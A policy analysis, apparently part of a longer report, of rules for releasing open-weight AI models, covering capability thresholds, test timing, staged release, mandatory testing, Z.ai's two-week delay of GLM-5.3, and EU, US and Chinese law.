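Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of their policies. One policy ruled out releasing any model with a "high" risk. A later version permits release if the developer shows that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. This may be reasonable for a closed model, but an open model's safeguards would have to keep working after other people retrain it.

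A threshold is only useful if developers test often enough to notice when a model crosses it. Suppose a company tests its newest model every three months. If capabilities double every 5.5 months, they grow about 1.5-fold between tests, so the company would have to set its limit at about two-thirds of the dangerous level to be sure of stopping in time. If capabilities double monthly, they grow eightfold between tests, and the limit would have to be an eighth of the dangerous level.

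It may be better to schedule tests by progress than by the calendar. One policy quoted in *Silent Revision* counts a model as notably more capable once it has at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. A developer whose effective compute doubles every 5.5 months would reach that threshold every 11 months, or every two months if it doubles monthly. But this trigger could miss a model like GLM-5.3, which became much better at hacking through post-training on an unchanged base. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend new tests after any material change to a model's data, training methods or tools.

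The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers first offer a model as a service and release its weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time. But a service has filters and monitoring that a private copy lacks, so a trouble-free trial is weak evidence that releasing the weights would be safe.

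In a takeoff, a fixed delay before release would leave the published model further behind the leader. This would help if the leader's systems were protecting everyone, but a hospital that patches its own computers would get no extra time to do so.

Another rule would allow a release once defences are in place. Because it sets no date, it could in principle work however fast capabilities rise. But somebody has to decide which defences are enough, and some take much longer to prepare than others. Fixing the known backlog of open-source flaws could take years, and in a takeoff new dangers would appear before defenders had dealt with the old ones. A strict version of the rule would amount to a permanent ban on releasing the most capable models. Requiring only a short, specific list of defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would be more workable.

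### Testing before release

Dario Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while exempting weaker ones. The Decoder reports that under his June 2026 plan, qualified outsiders would test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, made eight days before Amodei's, could not block a release.

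Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so an open model would have to pass its safety tests on the first attempt. But these tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

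When a result is inconclusive, a regulator could allow a model as a monitored service but not yet as a download. That would be stricter on open weights because releasing them is irreversible, a reason that is easier to defend than a general assumption that open models are worse.

Testing could also lead to more openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Fast progress could leave none, because a model that was safe enough might be obsolete by its release date.

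### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had trained it to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the developers had intended.

Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave a wider group access through its own service, and published the weights last. It added filters, monitoring and refusal training, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used them.

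*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia works with Z.ai, so it is not impartial, but the delay sets a useful precedent.

It's harder to say what the two weeks achieved. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives benchmark scores but no results from the security partners, and it describes no change to the weights during the delay. Anthropic later got around the model's safeguards, which suggests that any strengthening was modest. Before the tests were over, Z.ai had also announced how long the delay would last, so it probably expected to publish unless the tests revealed something much worse.

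The caution focused on the largest model. Z.ai also made a smaller one, GLM-5.3 Flash, which programmers had been using without knowing who had built it. Z.ai published the weights when it confirmed it had built the model. Kumari reports that Flash combined two known flaws in Chrome into a working attack after Anthropic gave it public information about them. This took eight hours and cost $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. A rule that covers only a company's best model could miss one that is cheaper to run and still dangerous.

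On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman explains that OpenAI had been giving its strongest hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, and urges companies to use AI to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers find them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories benefit from scrutiny of open models, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in such warnings.

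Reassuring evidence about the best open model went out of date within weeks. Kimi K3 never took full control of its target in the ExploitBench tests in July, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that alarm about open models might therefore be exaggerated. But GLM-5.3 took full control repeatedly when Anthropic ran it on the same benchmark.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules that apply to open models, but it does not ban open release. It exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

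The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each active parameter, so Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the limit after about 16 trillion tokens. GLM-5.3 has only 40 billion, so it would need about 42 trillion. GLM-5.3 could therefore fall below the limit while Kimi K3 exceeds it, even though GLM-5.3 is better at hacking. However, later training also counts toward the limit, and the European Commission can designate models that use less. In a takeoff, the limit would soon become outdated, because after ten doublings of software efficiency a developer could reach the same ability with about a thousandth of the computing.

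The European code of practice for these models also seems to let companies compare their security measures with those of open models. Williams and colleagues say it is less clear whether companies can do the same with measures against misuse. If they can, the same ratchet could occur in Europe.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to leading models. The Next Web reported that summer that the framework covered certain closed models but apparently not open ones, whose release can't be reversed. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details, so outsiders can't easily check whether it now covers open models. Officials also considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models,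 according to the reports that prompted the industry letter in July, but the government has not done so. California's requirements for frontier developers are mainly about disclosing how they manage risks.

China's leaders have sent mixed signals. On 17 July, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but in the same speech he warned about AI's advance. Limits on open models may now be necessary, according to The Wire China. Tse and colleagues report that a national standards body has recommended clearer rules on prohibited uses and on disclosing risks. But Graham Webster of Stanford says existing Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, The Next Web reports.

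Özcan and colleagues compared the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, and found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights.

### Foreign developers and late tests

Each rule has to cope with developers in countries that don't apply it, and with tests that finish after the model is already public.

| Rule | If developers abroad ignore it | If tests come late |
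|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | A foreign release raises the baseline for everyone | Developers compare their model with an outdated baseline |
| Fixed threshold | Domestic developers hold back, and people download a foreign model | A model crosses the limit before anyone notices |
| Set delay | The benefit ends once someone else publishes an equal model | Testers gain time, if they have access to the model |
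| Defences first | The defences still work against foreign models | Defenders may prepare for the wrong danger |
| Mandatory testing | Foreign weights spread untested | The release waits, or the agency approves it on weak evidence |

Foreign developers are a serious problem for any American or European rule, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. An American licensing law would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in China.

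The developer of the best open model can still give defenders more time by delaying its release. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were roughly tied on general ability, but GLM-5.3 was far better at exploiting flaws. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.3 back longer, defenders would have had extra time until another company published a model as good at exploiting flaws, perhaps months later. A developer several months behind the best open model would give defenders almost no extra time by waiting.

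Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to include China. He argues that limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Xi's warning and Z.ai's delay are slight evidence for this. Until there is an agreement, building defences is the only rule in the table whose benefits don't depend on what foreign developers do.

Tests already come late at the present pace. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. On 1 October, about a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 became public, the press reported Anthropic's tests of that model. Both evaluations could have informed a decision about release if the testers had received the models earlier.

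Mandatory testing would solve this only if developers had to wait for the results. The pressure not to wait would grow in a takeoff. If capabilities doubled every month, a model that matched the frontier when a three-month test began would be one-eighth as capable as the newest model when the test ended. Its developer would have a strong incentive to push for quick approval or move to a country that didn't require the test.
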